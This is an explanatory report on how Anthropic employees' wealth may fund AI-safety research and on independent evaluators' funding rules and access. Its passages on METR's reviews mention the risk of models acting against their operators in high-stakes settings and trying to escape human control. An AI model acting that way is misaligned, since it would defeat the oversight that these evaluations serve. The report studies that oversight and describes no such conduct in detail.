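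The organisations that choose grants have grown more slowly than this. Coefficient Giving took about ten years to reach 180 employees, a number that Berger said would have surprised him at the start. With the same ratio of staff to dollars given, it would need 900 to 1,800 people to give five to ten times as much. The Gates Foundation, which also intended to stay small, employs one or two thousand. Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually "just sit in an account for another year".

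AI companies compete with research groups and their funders for the same people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to run the OpenAI Foundation's health programme. People also move the other way, as Paul Christiano did when he left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit. But the companies can offer shares, larger computing budgets and access to unreleased models.

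Anthropic's match gives even a selfless researcher a reason to join the company. Even on the newer terms, an employee with $10 million of shares can send $5 million to charity, enough to employ ten researchers for a year at $500,000 each. She may reasonably conclude that this does more good than working at a nonprofit. If many researchers reason like this, nonprofits will have more money but fewer researchers to hire.

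More money can also raise pay without producing much more research. If two laboratories compete for the same scientist and both receive large grants, the winner pays a higher salary and the other still has a vacancy. Higher pay keeps some researchers from leaving for the companies and attracts people from other fields, but the newcomers take time to train.

Universities are one way around the shortage, because they already have laboratories, students and payroll staff. Reich says they could absorb $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. In 2024, most of the superalignment grants from OpenAI's nonprofit went to universities. Donors can also pay for computing power and for AI systems that do part of the research, which require fewer new employees. But many safety experiments require access to the best AI models, so a group that spends its grants this way may return some of the money to the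 companies it studies.

### Whether other donors should give first

Jeff Kaufman, the SecureBio researcher, argued in December 2025 that people who share the interests of Anthropic's staff should give sooner than they had planned. His example is a donor with $200,000 for a charity that expects $1 million from everyone else this year and $10 million next year. If she gives $100,000 now, giving the other $100,000 this year as well would increase the charity's budget by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while giving it next year would increase that year's budget by only 1%, from $10 million to $10.1 million.

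An early gift can also prepare a charity for later ones. A laboratory needs a manager before it can use a large grant, so a gift that pays for hiring a manager this year lets the laboratory use a large grant next year. Berger also favors early giving by donors who already have cash, because other funders may have paid for the best opportunities within a year or two.

The opposing argument is that the new money may be smaller than people expect, or arrive later. Marcus Abramovitch made this argument in June 2026, in the comments on *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blog post that urged readers to start new charities at once. He thought that few people who promise to give away a fortune do so, and that nobody can build a large organisation before it has the money. He offered an even bet that Dario Amodei would give away less than $1 billion before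 June 2027.

Another commenter, Lorenzo Buonanno, replied that Amodei had given $10,000 to GiveWell when he was a graduate student and that Daniela Amodei was active on GiveWell's board. This is some evidence that they mean what they say, though both are much smaller commitments than giving away $16 billion. The bet would reveal little about Amodei's intentions, because Anthropic's lockup stops him from giving away most of his shares until after the bet ends.

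John Salter, who had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global wellbeing charities, commented on the same post that all of them were short of money and none had seen new interest from Anthropic's staff. His sample was small, predated the listing, and came from a different field than AI safety. Still, a charity that expanded in early 2026 in the hope of Anthropic money would have had to wait at least a year for most of it.

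A single donor who follows Kaufman's advice risks little. If the new money never arrives and everyone else gives $1 million in both years, her charity has $1.2 million and then $1 million, when $1.1 million each year would have been better. The risk is greater if the donors who give that $1 million a year all bring next year's gifts forward too. The charity then has $2 million this year and hires accordingly, but has nothing next year if the new money fails to arrive. Groups that had relied on the FTX Future Fund went through something similar in 2022. A charity can protect itself by spending an early gift over two or three years, although it then grows more slowly.

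Kaufman's reasoning also applies only to causes that the new donors will support. According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, was unlikely to receive much money from the sale of Anthropic's shares. PauseAI's supporters therefore have no reason to expect a large increase in donations next year, so they gain less by hurrying.

### How charities have prepared

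Coefficient Giving has acted on the argument for giving early. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, about as much as it had directed to all causes in 2025. It also lowered its standard for global health grants. It used to require a grant to do about 2,000 times as much good as giving the same money to someone on an ordinary American income. It now accepts about 1,000 times, according to ICTworks, so that charities can grow enough to use larger gifts later. Coefficient called this a bet, since the later gifts depend on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". If those gifts do not arrive, it will have paid for some grants it would once have rejected, though they will still have done a lot of good.

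GiveDirectly spent months looking for obstacles to its growth, and one was the supply of phones. Recipients need a mobile phone to receive the money, so GiveDirectly offers them one for about $15, usually subtracted from the first payment. In 2026 it raised investment for a supply chain that can provide many more phones. Its president, Nick Allardice, told Pollard that he felt "cautious optimism" but could not be sure what would happen. The phones will be useful even if the gifts turn out small, so investing in them is a safer way to prepare than hiring hundreds of people.

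Research groups can make fewer preparations of this kind, because their main shortage is of people. Bentham's Bulldog calls for more regranting, more grantmakers and more organisations that help founders start charities. Ransohoff has suggested a programme for nonprofits modelled on Y Combinator, which gives new companies money and advice. Such a programme could begin with small grants in 2026 and increase them as groups proved themselves, so that some would be ready for larger gifts after the lockups end.

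Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, has advised charities to prepare for public attention as well as money. He expects journalists to take more interest in groups that receive Anthropic wealth, and wants those groups to invest in "high-integrity conduct" beforehand. Cameron Meyer Shorb directs the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare. He expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes, but he told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder, and he sees an important role for mid-sized donors. A charity that follows his advice would seek modest gifts from many Anthropic employees, though all of those gifts would still rise and fall with the same share price.

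## How a funder's interests can shape research

Donors can influence research without asking anyone for a particular result. Studies covering thousands of medical trials show that company-funded trials tend to favour the company's product. In computing research, industry ties are common, and more so in some topics than others. Nobody appears to have measured whether gifts from AI company employees change what safety researchers publish, and most of those gifts have yet to reach a charity.

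### Five ways money can influence research

The most basic way a funder can shape research is by choosing which groups to fund. Suppose ten honest research groups each publish two papers a year. Five think current safety methods work well, and the other five doubt it. Donors who agree with the first five pay for them to triple their output. The field then publishes 30 optimistic papers a year and 10 pessimistic ones, although no researcher has changed their mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". If this were happening, the balance of published findings would shift as the money arrived, but each group would reach the same kinds of conclusions before and after its grant.

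Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the American tobacco industry's research council spent more than $130 million on independent research, which led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of it was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The equivalent in AI safety would be plenty of research on precautions that companies can easily adopt, and little on whether they should slow down.

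Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down", Transformer reported. He may be right that this approach achieves more, but it also burdens Anthropic least. If money were influencing which questions groups study, they would change topics after receiving grants, and donors without AI shares would fund topics that donors with AI shares avoided.

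Researchers may also withhold or soften unwelcome findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from research on Facebook. When Meta studied the platform's benefits for well-being, it counted a result as real if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter test, which adjusted for the number of outcomes checked. They found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, a result that failed the stricter test but would have passed the one used for well-being. The stricter test is better practice, so the problem is the inconsistency. At a safety nonprofit, signs of withholding or softening would include planned studies that never appear and conclusions milder than the results support.

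A research group's future budget can depend on an AI company's share price. Suppose a group expects $2 million a year from an Anthropic engineer's donor-advised fund, which still holds Anthropic shares. If the group published a critical report that lowered the share price by 1%, it would lose about $20,000 a year. If the report also created a one-in-ten risk that the engineer would stop giving, the expected loss from that risk would be $200,000 a year. For most findings, fear of offending the donor is therefore the stronger pressure. The share price matters more when a group recommends something that would greatly reduce the company's value, such as a halt to AI development. If the share price influenced research, groups waiting for gifts of shares would be more cautious than groups that already held cash, especially just before a lockup ends.

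Social ties between donors and researchers can have similar effects. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. If social ties mattered, researchers with friends at Anthropic would criticise it less than others, even if they received no money from its staff. Donors would also favour people they knew over equally good strangers. These ties do not always prevent criticism. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

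### What drug trials show

Medicine has the best evidence on funding bias because it has many similar trials and most published reports name the funder. Researchers typically collect the trials of one type of drug, group them by funding source and compare the results, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in company-funded studies compared with other studies. The range after each ratio is its 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

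| Outcome | Company-funded compared with other studies | If 50 of 100 other studies had this outcome, company-funded studies would have | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 times as often (1.17 to 1.37) | 64 of 100 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51) | 67 of 100 | 29 | Low |
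| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often (0.64 to 2.93) | Too uncertain to say | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often (0.70 to 0.98) | 42 of 100 | 6 | Not stated |

The last row shows that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies than in others, which is some evidence that authors soften or overstate what they find.

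Cochrane found that company-funded studies did as well as others on most standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). Careless methods therefore do not explain the difference. Cochrane concluded that these studies have a bias that the standard checks miss. A company can, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the difference may also arise innocently, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

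*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 409 highly cited trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those that also had other funding. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary trials, since doctors tend to cite successful treatments more often than failures. The gap between the two groups suggests that even partial funding from elsewhere may reduce a sponsor's influence, though it could also arise because companies choose to fund trials of their most promising drugs alone.

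### How closely an employee's gift resembles a company's drug trial

Drug companies usually have much more control over a trial than an Anthropic employee has over a research group that she supports.

| | Trial that a drug company runs | Grant from an employee's donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The company | Usually the research group |
| Who holds the data? | Often the company | The research group |
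| Can the funder block publication? | Sometimes, depending on the contract | Normally not |
| What does a bad result cost the funder? | Sales of the product | A little of the value of her remaining shares |
| Can the funder refuse to pay for the next study? | Yes | Yes |

The employee also has less to lose. If a study lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, its shareholders would together lose about $15 billion at the listing price, while an employee who still owned $5 million of shares would lose $50,000. That is not trivial, but many of these employees joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they may value an accurate warning more than the money. Cochrane's figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting how employees' gifts will affect research.

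The two are most alike in the last row of the table. An employee can choose groups whose views she likes and stop supporting one that disappoints her, without needing a contract or control over data.

Some arrangements are closer to a drug trial. When a nonprofit tests an AI model before its release, a bad result could reduce sales, and the company decides how much access the nonprofit gets. A nonprofit can be in this position without taking the company's money, as in the Hugging Face investigation. The OpenAI Foundation's grants fall in between, because the Foundation is a charity but most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

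The medical evidence is also less informative about basic research, such as work on what happens inside an AI model. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* pointed out that Cochrane had reviewed clinical trials, and that researchers knew less about how company money affects laboratory science. It added that the little evidence available was not reassuring.

### What studies of computing research show

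Most studies of computing count how many researchers have industry ties, which is easier than testing whether those ties change results. In an early and much-discussed count, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at four leading universities: Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including OpenAI, at any point in a professor's career.

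| Professors | Had company money | Had none | Unknown | Share of those with known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 AI ethics researchers with known histories (97%) had some tie to a company. However, an old internship was enough to count, and the histories of another 16 were unknown. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected. Professors who wrote about AI ethics were no more likely to have received company money than other AI professors, so the count is not evidence that companies singled out likely critics. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

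Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, according to the papers' acknowledgements. Of these company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Citation counts do not show whether the findings were biased. Companies may fund work that already tends to reach more people, or their funding may help it do so. Company-funded teams also often have more computing power and better data, which may explain part of the difference.

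*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on how computers process language, 28% had at least one author at a company, and the share for 2024 alone was more than a third. The two studies cover different fields and periods and define a tie differently, so a paper with a Google employee among its authors counts in this study but may not in the other. Neither count would include a university researcher whose laboratory received a company employee's private donation.

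The evidence on the choice of questions is better. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for any author who had recently worked for, published with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Such a tie existed for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the 295 revealed one. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

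Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics. Three had about the expected number of ties. Research on why people share misinformation had more, and research on how the platforms themselves spread information had fewer. This is consistent with companies preferring to support studies of their users' behaviour over studies of their products. The team could not tell whether the companies had changed what researchers studied or had supported people who already studied users.

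They measured social ties between journal editors and authors, which is rarely done. Among papers handled by editors with industry ties, 11% had an author who had recently published with the editor. They found no such cases among editors without industry ties. Close circles of colleagues are common in many fields, but in these results they overlapped with company money.

In AI safety, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and only the universities still paid attention to bias in models' answers. Work on high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial errors, made up 4%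 of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

The gap is in the direction critics would predict, but it is only two points. University researchers neglected these problems almost as much, perhaps because only the companies have detailed records of how people use their models. The comparison also concerns research inside companies, where managers can set the agenda directly, unlike employees who donate to an outside group.

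None of these studies could reliably detect the new donations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that their method misses unrestricted gifts and share ownership. They checked editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Gifts through donor-advised funds would probably be even harder to find.

### The argument over AI safety funding

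Critics argue that AI wealth will leave some groups short of money, buy goodwill for the companies and tie safety research to the companies' share prices. Defenders reply that the donors are independent of one another and that the alternatives are worse. The table shows which of these claims are supported by data.

| Claim | Data so far |
|---|---|
| Staff donors will not fund groups that want AI development stopped | None; nobody has published a breakdown of their gifts |
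| Grants buy goodwill for AI companies | Historical cases from tobacco; no measurements for AI safety |
| Safety funding rises and falls with AI share prices | Good data on shareholdings and prices; little yet on grants |
| Employees choose individually | Clear from how the programme works; no data on how much their choices differ |
| The match ignores the cause | The known terms set no preference among charitable causes |
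| New donors reduce dependence on one funder | Manifund's list, which expects a smaller share from Coefficient in 2026 |
| Philanthropy can act before governments do | One prominent case, the Hugging Face investigation |

Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has accused the grantmaker Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, which Coefficient funds. Critics expect Anthropic's staff to withhold funding from such groups for the same reason, since their shares could lose most of their value if governments halted AI development.

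A donor may also refuse to fund PauseAI out of a sincere belief that a halt is impossible, or that less careful developers would ignore it. Transformer expected Anthropic's staff to give little to PauseAI or to groups that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. A donor who cared only about the share price would have good reason to support groups that want less regulation. If that forecast is right, the donors' beliefs affect their giving more than their shares do, though people can also come to believe what suits them financially. Comparing their grants with those of similar donors who own no AI shares would help to separate the influence of belief from that of financial interest.

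Anthropic's programme also makes it hard to exclude a group from funding completely, because each employee chooses where to give. The match depends on when she joined and how many shares she pledges. A charity that wants a halt therefore needs only one or two sympathetic early employees. Someone with $20 million in a donor-advised fund could give the charity $1 million a year for 20 years.

Some staff do hold such critical views. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). But donors who choose separately can still favor the same kinds of groups if they think alike or use the same advisers. Transformer noted that many groups that monitor Anthropic already employ people who share its staff's outlook. One unusual donor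 could keep a critical group running, but the groups that most donors like would grow much faster.

The charge that companies use grants to gain goodwill has a clear precedent. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that at a 1990 trial in Mississippi over harm from cigarettes, jurors saw a list of universities and medical schools that the tobacco industry's council had supported. An AI company could use its own grants in the same way. An employee's gift is less useful for this purpose because the public usually cannot see who made it, though the employee might gain the research group's goodwill by telling its staff about the gift.

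Such grants could also harm the groups that receive them. According to Transformer, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that critics could portray these groups as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Priya Shanker argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that new AI donors cannot buy legitimacy. She says Mark Zuckerberg underestimated the need for local trust when he gave $100 million to reform schools in Newark, New Jersey. If she is right, donors will gain less goodwill than critics fear, but research groups could still lose some public trust.

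The charge that funding is tied to share prices has the best supporting data, since swings in Anthropic's share price have already changed the value of the charitable pools by tens of billions of dollars. The effect on safety research would be smaller than those swings suggest. Manifund expects donors other than the OpenAI Foundation to give about $1.6 billion in 2026. Suppose the four pools of AI company wealth added about $1.1 billion a year, as in the earlier example with a separate payout rate for each pool. If share prices then halved and payout rates stayed the same, total funding would fall by about 20%, from $2.7 billion to $2.15 billion. Many groups would have to cut staff, but most of the field would survive.

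The true figure could be higher, because some established donors also have money in Anthropic. The most important case is Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025. The stake is worth billions of dollars, according to a New York Times report quoted in Matrice Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

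The transfer removes the couple's personal financial interest in those shares, which is more than most donors with AI wealth have done. But the nonprofit's budget may still depend on Anthropic's share price. Because the nonprofit is unnamed, outsiders cannot tell whether it funds AI safety or has sold any of the shares. The couple had given away more than $4 billion by November 2025, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). They have other money to give, but an Anthropic stake worth billions could still affect how much safety research they can support.

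Moskovitz's public statements are evidence against the simplest version of Elmore's charge. He once attended Anthropic's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, but on the day the company went public in November 2026, he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing". A former investor who wanted to protect the share price would hardly have said that on that day. Still, he called for much less than the halt that PauseAI wants, and his statement does not show how Coefficient's staff judged Elmore's group.

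TNW adds that a fall in AI share prices would reduce the money for checking AI companies just when the need for checks grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why prices fell. After a serious accident, the public would want more scrutiny and donors would have less money to pay for it. If prices fell because customers had lost interest in AI, the companies might build fewer powerful models, and there could be less to check. The fall would also reduce funding less if donors had already sold shares.

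New donors make the field less dependent on Coefficient's judgement. A group that Coefficient rejects will have more places to apply, and a group that it supports will have less reason to fear losing any one grant. But the new donors do little to protect the field from a fall in AI shares, since much of their money comes from the same two companies.

Coefficient's Alexander Berger denies that his organisation represents Anthropic's interests. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in the interview that TNW summarised. He also argues that donors can act before governments do. The Hugging Face investigation supports this argument, because Coefficient had awarded Redwood Research its grant eight months before anyone knew that OpenAI would need outside investigators.

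The investigation is weaker evidence of independence, because OpenAI decided whom to invite and no donor could have forced it to grant access. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He thinks AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry faces some form of accountability. Yet he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than almost anyone else.

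## How research groups protect their independence

Some groups that study AI companies refuse money from those companies and their staff. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has one of the strictest rules against this. It still needs Anthropic's permission to see most of what it reviews at the company, and in November 2026 Anthropic removed much of the evidence from a METR report before publication.

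### What different groups accept

The table compares six groups. The entries for METR and Epoch AI come from their own websites, and the others from a survey that Transformer published in March 2026.

| Group | Work | Money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models and reviews companies' risk reports | None from either, but it accepts free use of models |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Supports reporters and publishes Transformer | None from developers of the most advanced AI, and currently none from their staff |
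| Epoch AI | Publishes data on AI progress | Accepts money from companies, including Google |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy on AI risk | No published rule on staff donations |
| FAR AI | Technical safety research | No published rule on staff donations |
| MIRI | Argues for halting the most advanced AI development | No published rule on staff donations |

METR has tightened its rule on donations from people who work at AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier forum post that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter than this. It now refuses all donations "made by or at the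 direction of frontier AI company employees".

METR can afford to refuse this money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A small laboratory with two or three donors would find it much harder to keep the same rule.

Epoch AI gets most of its income from grants and donations but also has contracts with AI companies. OpenAI paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, and later explained that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", as in older industries. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, but the law bars those auditors from owning shares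 in their clients.

The lack of a rule matters most for the groups with the most serious conflicts of interest, because they are also the most likely to receive large offers. Transformer expected Anthropic's staff to give little to MIRI, because MIRI wants AI development to stop. It expected them to give much more to groups that do alignment research or run tests that Anthropic uses in its safety policy.

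### Why anonymous gifts make these rules hard to apply

When an Anthropic engineer recommends a grant from her donor-advised fund, the charity that hosts the fund is legally the donor. A ban on gifts from AI company employees, read literally, might therefore not cover her grant. METR's ban covers such grants because it also applies to gifts made at an employee's direction.

METR still has to find out who directed the gift. The host charity normally shares a donor's name only if she agrees, and it has no duty to identify her employer. METR's *Why donate?* recommends giving through the website every.org, which combines gifts and sends them on in batches. A batched payment does not by itself show who gave the money.

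A research group could ask everyone who gives more than, say, $5,000 to state their employer and whether they own shares in an AI company, and refuse the gift if they will not answer. The group would lose some donors who have no connection with AI but value their privacy, and it would have to trust the answers it received.

Rules based on employment miss some people with a large financial interest. They do not cover an engineer who has left Anthropic with $5 million of its shares, but they do cover a new employee whose shares have not yet vested. A rule based on share ownership would match the conflict of interest more closely, but groups would find it harder to check.

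AI wealth can reach even a group with a strict ban, as METR's list of supporters shows. The list includes Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports these two funders, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR also receives money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds. An Anthropic employee could give to such a fund, and its staff could then choose METR without the employee directing the gift. None of this breaks METR's rule, and these donors do not negotiate with METR over access to Anthropic. But some of METR's income may depend on AI share prices.

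### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly while depending on it for information. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from AI speeding up its own research was low, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

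A review in October covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their operators in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved some of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions.

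That review relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. METR had much more access for a larger study, published on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI accounted for most of the increase.

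METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, but details of how a company speeds up its research would also help outsiders judge how dangerous the acceleration is. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the assessment's conclusions depended on it, and METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

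The access produced information that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and described a speed-up of more than two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

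METR refuses company money, which is one reason to believe it would publish such a conclusion, but this gave it no control over its access to companies. Halfway through the study, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reported that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. METR also acknowledged that criticising the removal of evidence could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator might soften its criticism to keep that access, much as it might to keep a donor.

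Jobs create another conflict of interest that a ban on donations does not cover. A job that comes with Anthropic shares could matter far more to a researcher than a donation to their current employer. One member of METR's team discussed a position at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw.

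METR's published criticism is evidence against the claim that these ties make it a mouthpiece for Anthropic, though outsiders can't tell whether the criticism would have been harsher without the ties. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR can review only what a company agrees to show it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on auditors' private judgement. An accountant checks a company's books against settled standards, so readers can learn something from a short opinion. No such standards exist for deciding whether an AI model would try to escape human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop such standards, so removing evidence does more harm here than in an ordinary audit.

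### Anthropic's rules for its reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, as Transformer reported. But Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to such reviewers.

Whether such a donation creates a financial interest depends on its form. A nonprofit clearly has a financial interest in Anthropic if it holds donated shares. If it instead receives cash from an employee's donor-advised fund, it owns no part of the company but may need another gift next year. Under a narrow reading of the rule, it could still act as a reviewer even if Anthropic's staff supplied most of its budget.

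Anthropic used broader criteria in October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should own no shares in the company they review and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gifts from employees could count as financial dependence, though Anthropic would need to say how large a share of an evaluator's budget qualifies. Operational dependence is harder to avoid. METR uses free access to companies' models in its research, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the team equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

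Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators directly. In September it chose the consulting firm Accenture to test its models from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

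Accenture as a whole does not depend on this money. Even all of Anthropic's $1 billion would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty, the specialist unit that leads the work, is much smaller and could depend heavily on the money. A limit on financial dependence should therefore apply to the evaluation team as well as to its parent company.

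### An evaluator with 40% of its budget from one company's staff

Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models spends $10 million a year on 20 researchers. Anthropic's employees give it $4 million, and other donors give $6 million. The table shows its yearly budget under several remedies in normal conditions, after a critical report leads the employees to stop giving, and after Anthropic's share price halves and the employees' gifts halve with it. It assumes the other $6 million does not change.

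| Remedy | Normal conditions | Employees stop giving | Share price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $6m | $8m |
| Ban on gifts from AI company staff | $6m | $6m | $6m |
| Cap of 20% on gifts from one company's staff | $7.5m | $6m | $7.5m |
| Disclosure | $10m | $6m | $8m |
| Pooled fund that makes three-year grants | $10m | $10m until the grant ends | $10m until the grant ends |
| Endowment of $80m without AI shares | $10m | $10m | $10m |
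| Levy or public funding that replaces the $4m | $10m | $10m | $10m |

**Caps.** A cap limits how much funding a group can lose at once. METR's earlier limit of 50% would not have affected this evaluator. A limit on each donor might not affect it either, because 20 engineers who gave $200,000 each would each supply only 2% of the budget. The cap has to cover all of a company's employees together. If their gifts may be at most 20% of the total, the evaluator can accept $1.5 million from them (*x* = 0.2(6 + *x*), in millions). Unless other donors give more, it must turn down $2.5 million a year, the cost of five researchers. The cap protects it from a fall in the share price, because even if the employees' offer fell to $2 million, it would still be more than the evaluator can accept.

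**Disclosure.** The evaluator could publish the sources of its money with little effort, and readers could judge its work accordingly, but it would remain just as dependent on those sources. Some donors would object to being named publicly. The evaluator could instead publish only the share of its income that comes from Anthropic's employees, 40%, which is what readers most need to know. To calculate that share, it would first have to ask donors who employs them.

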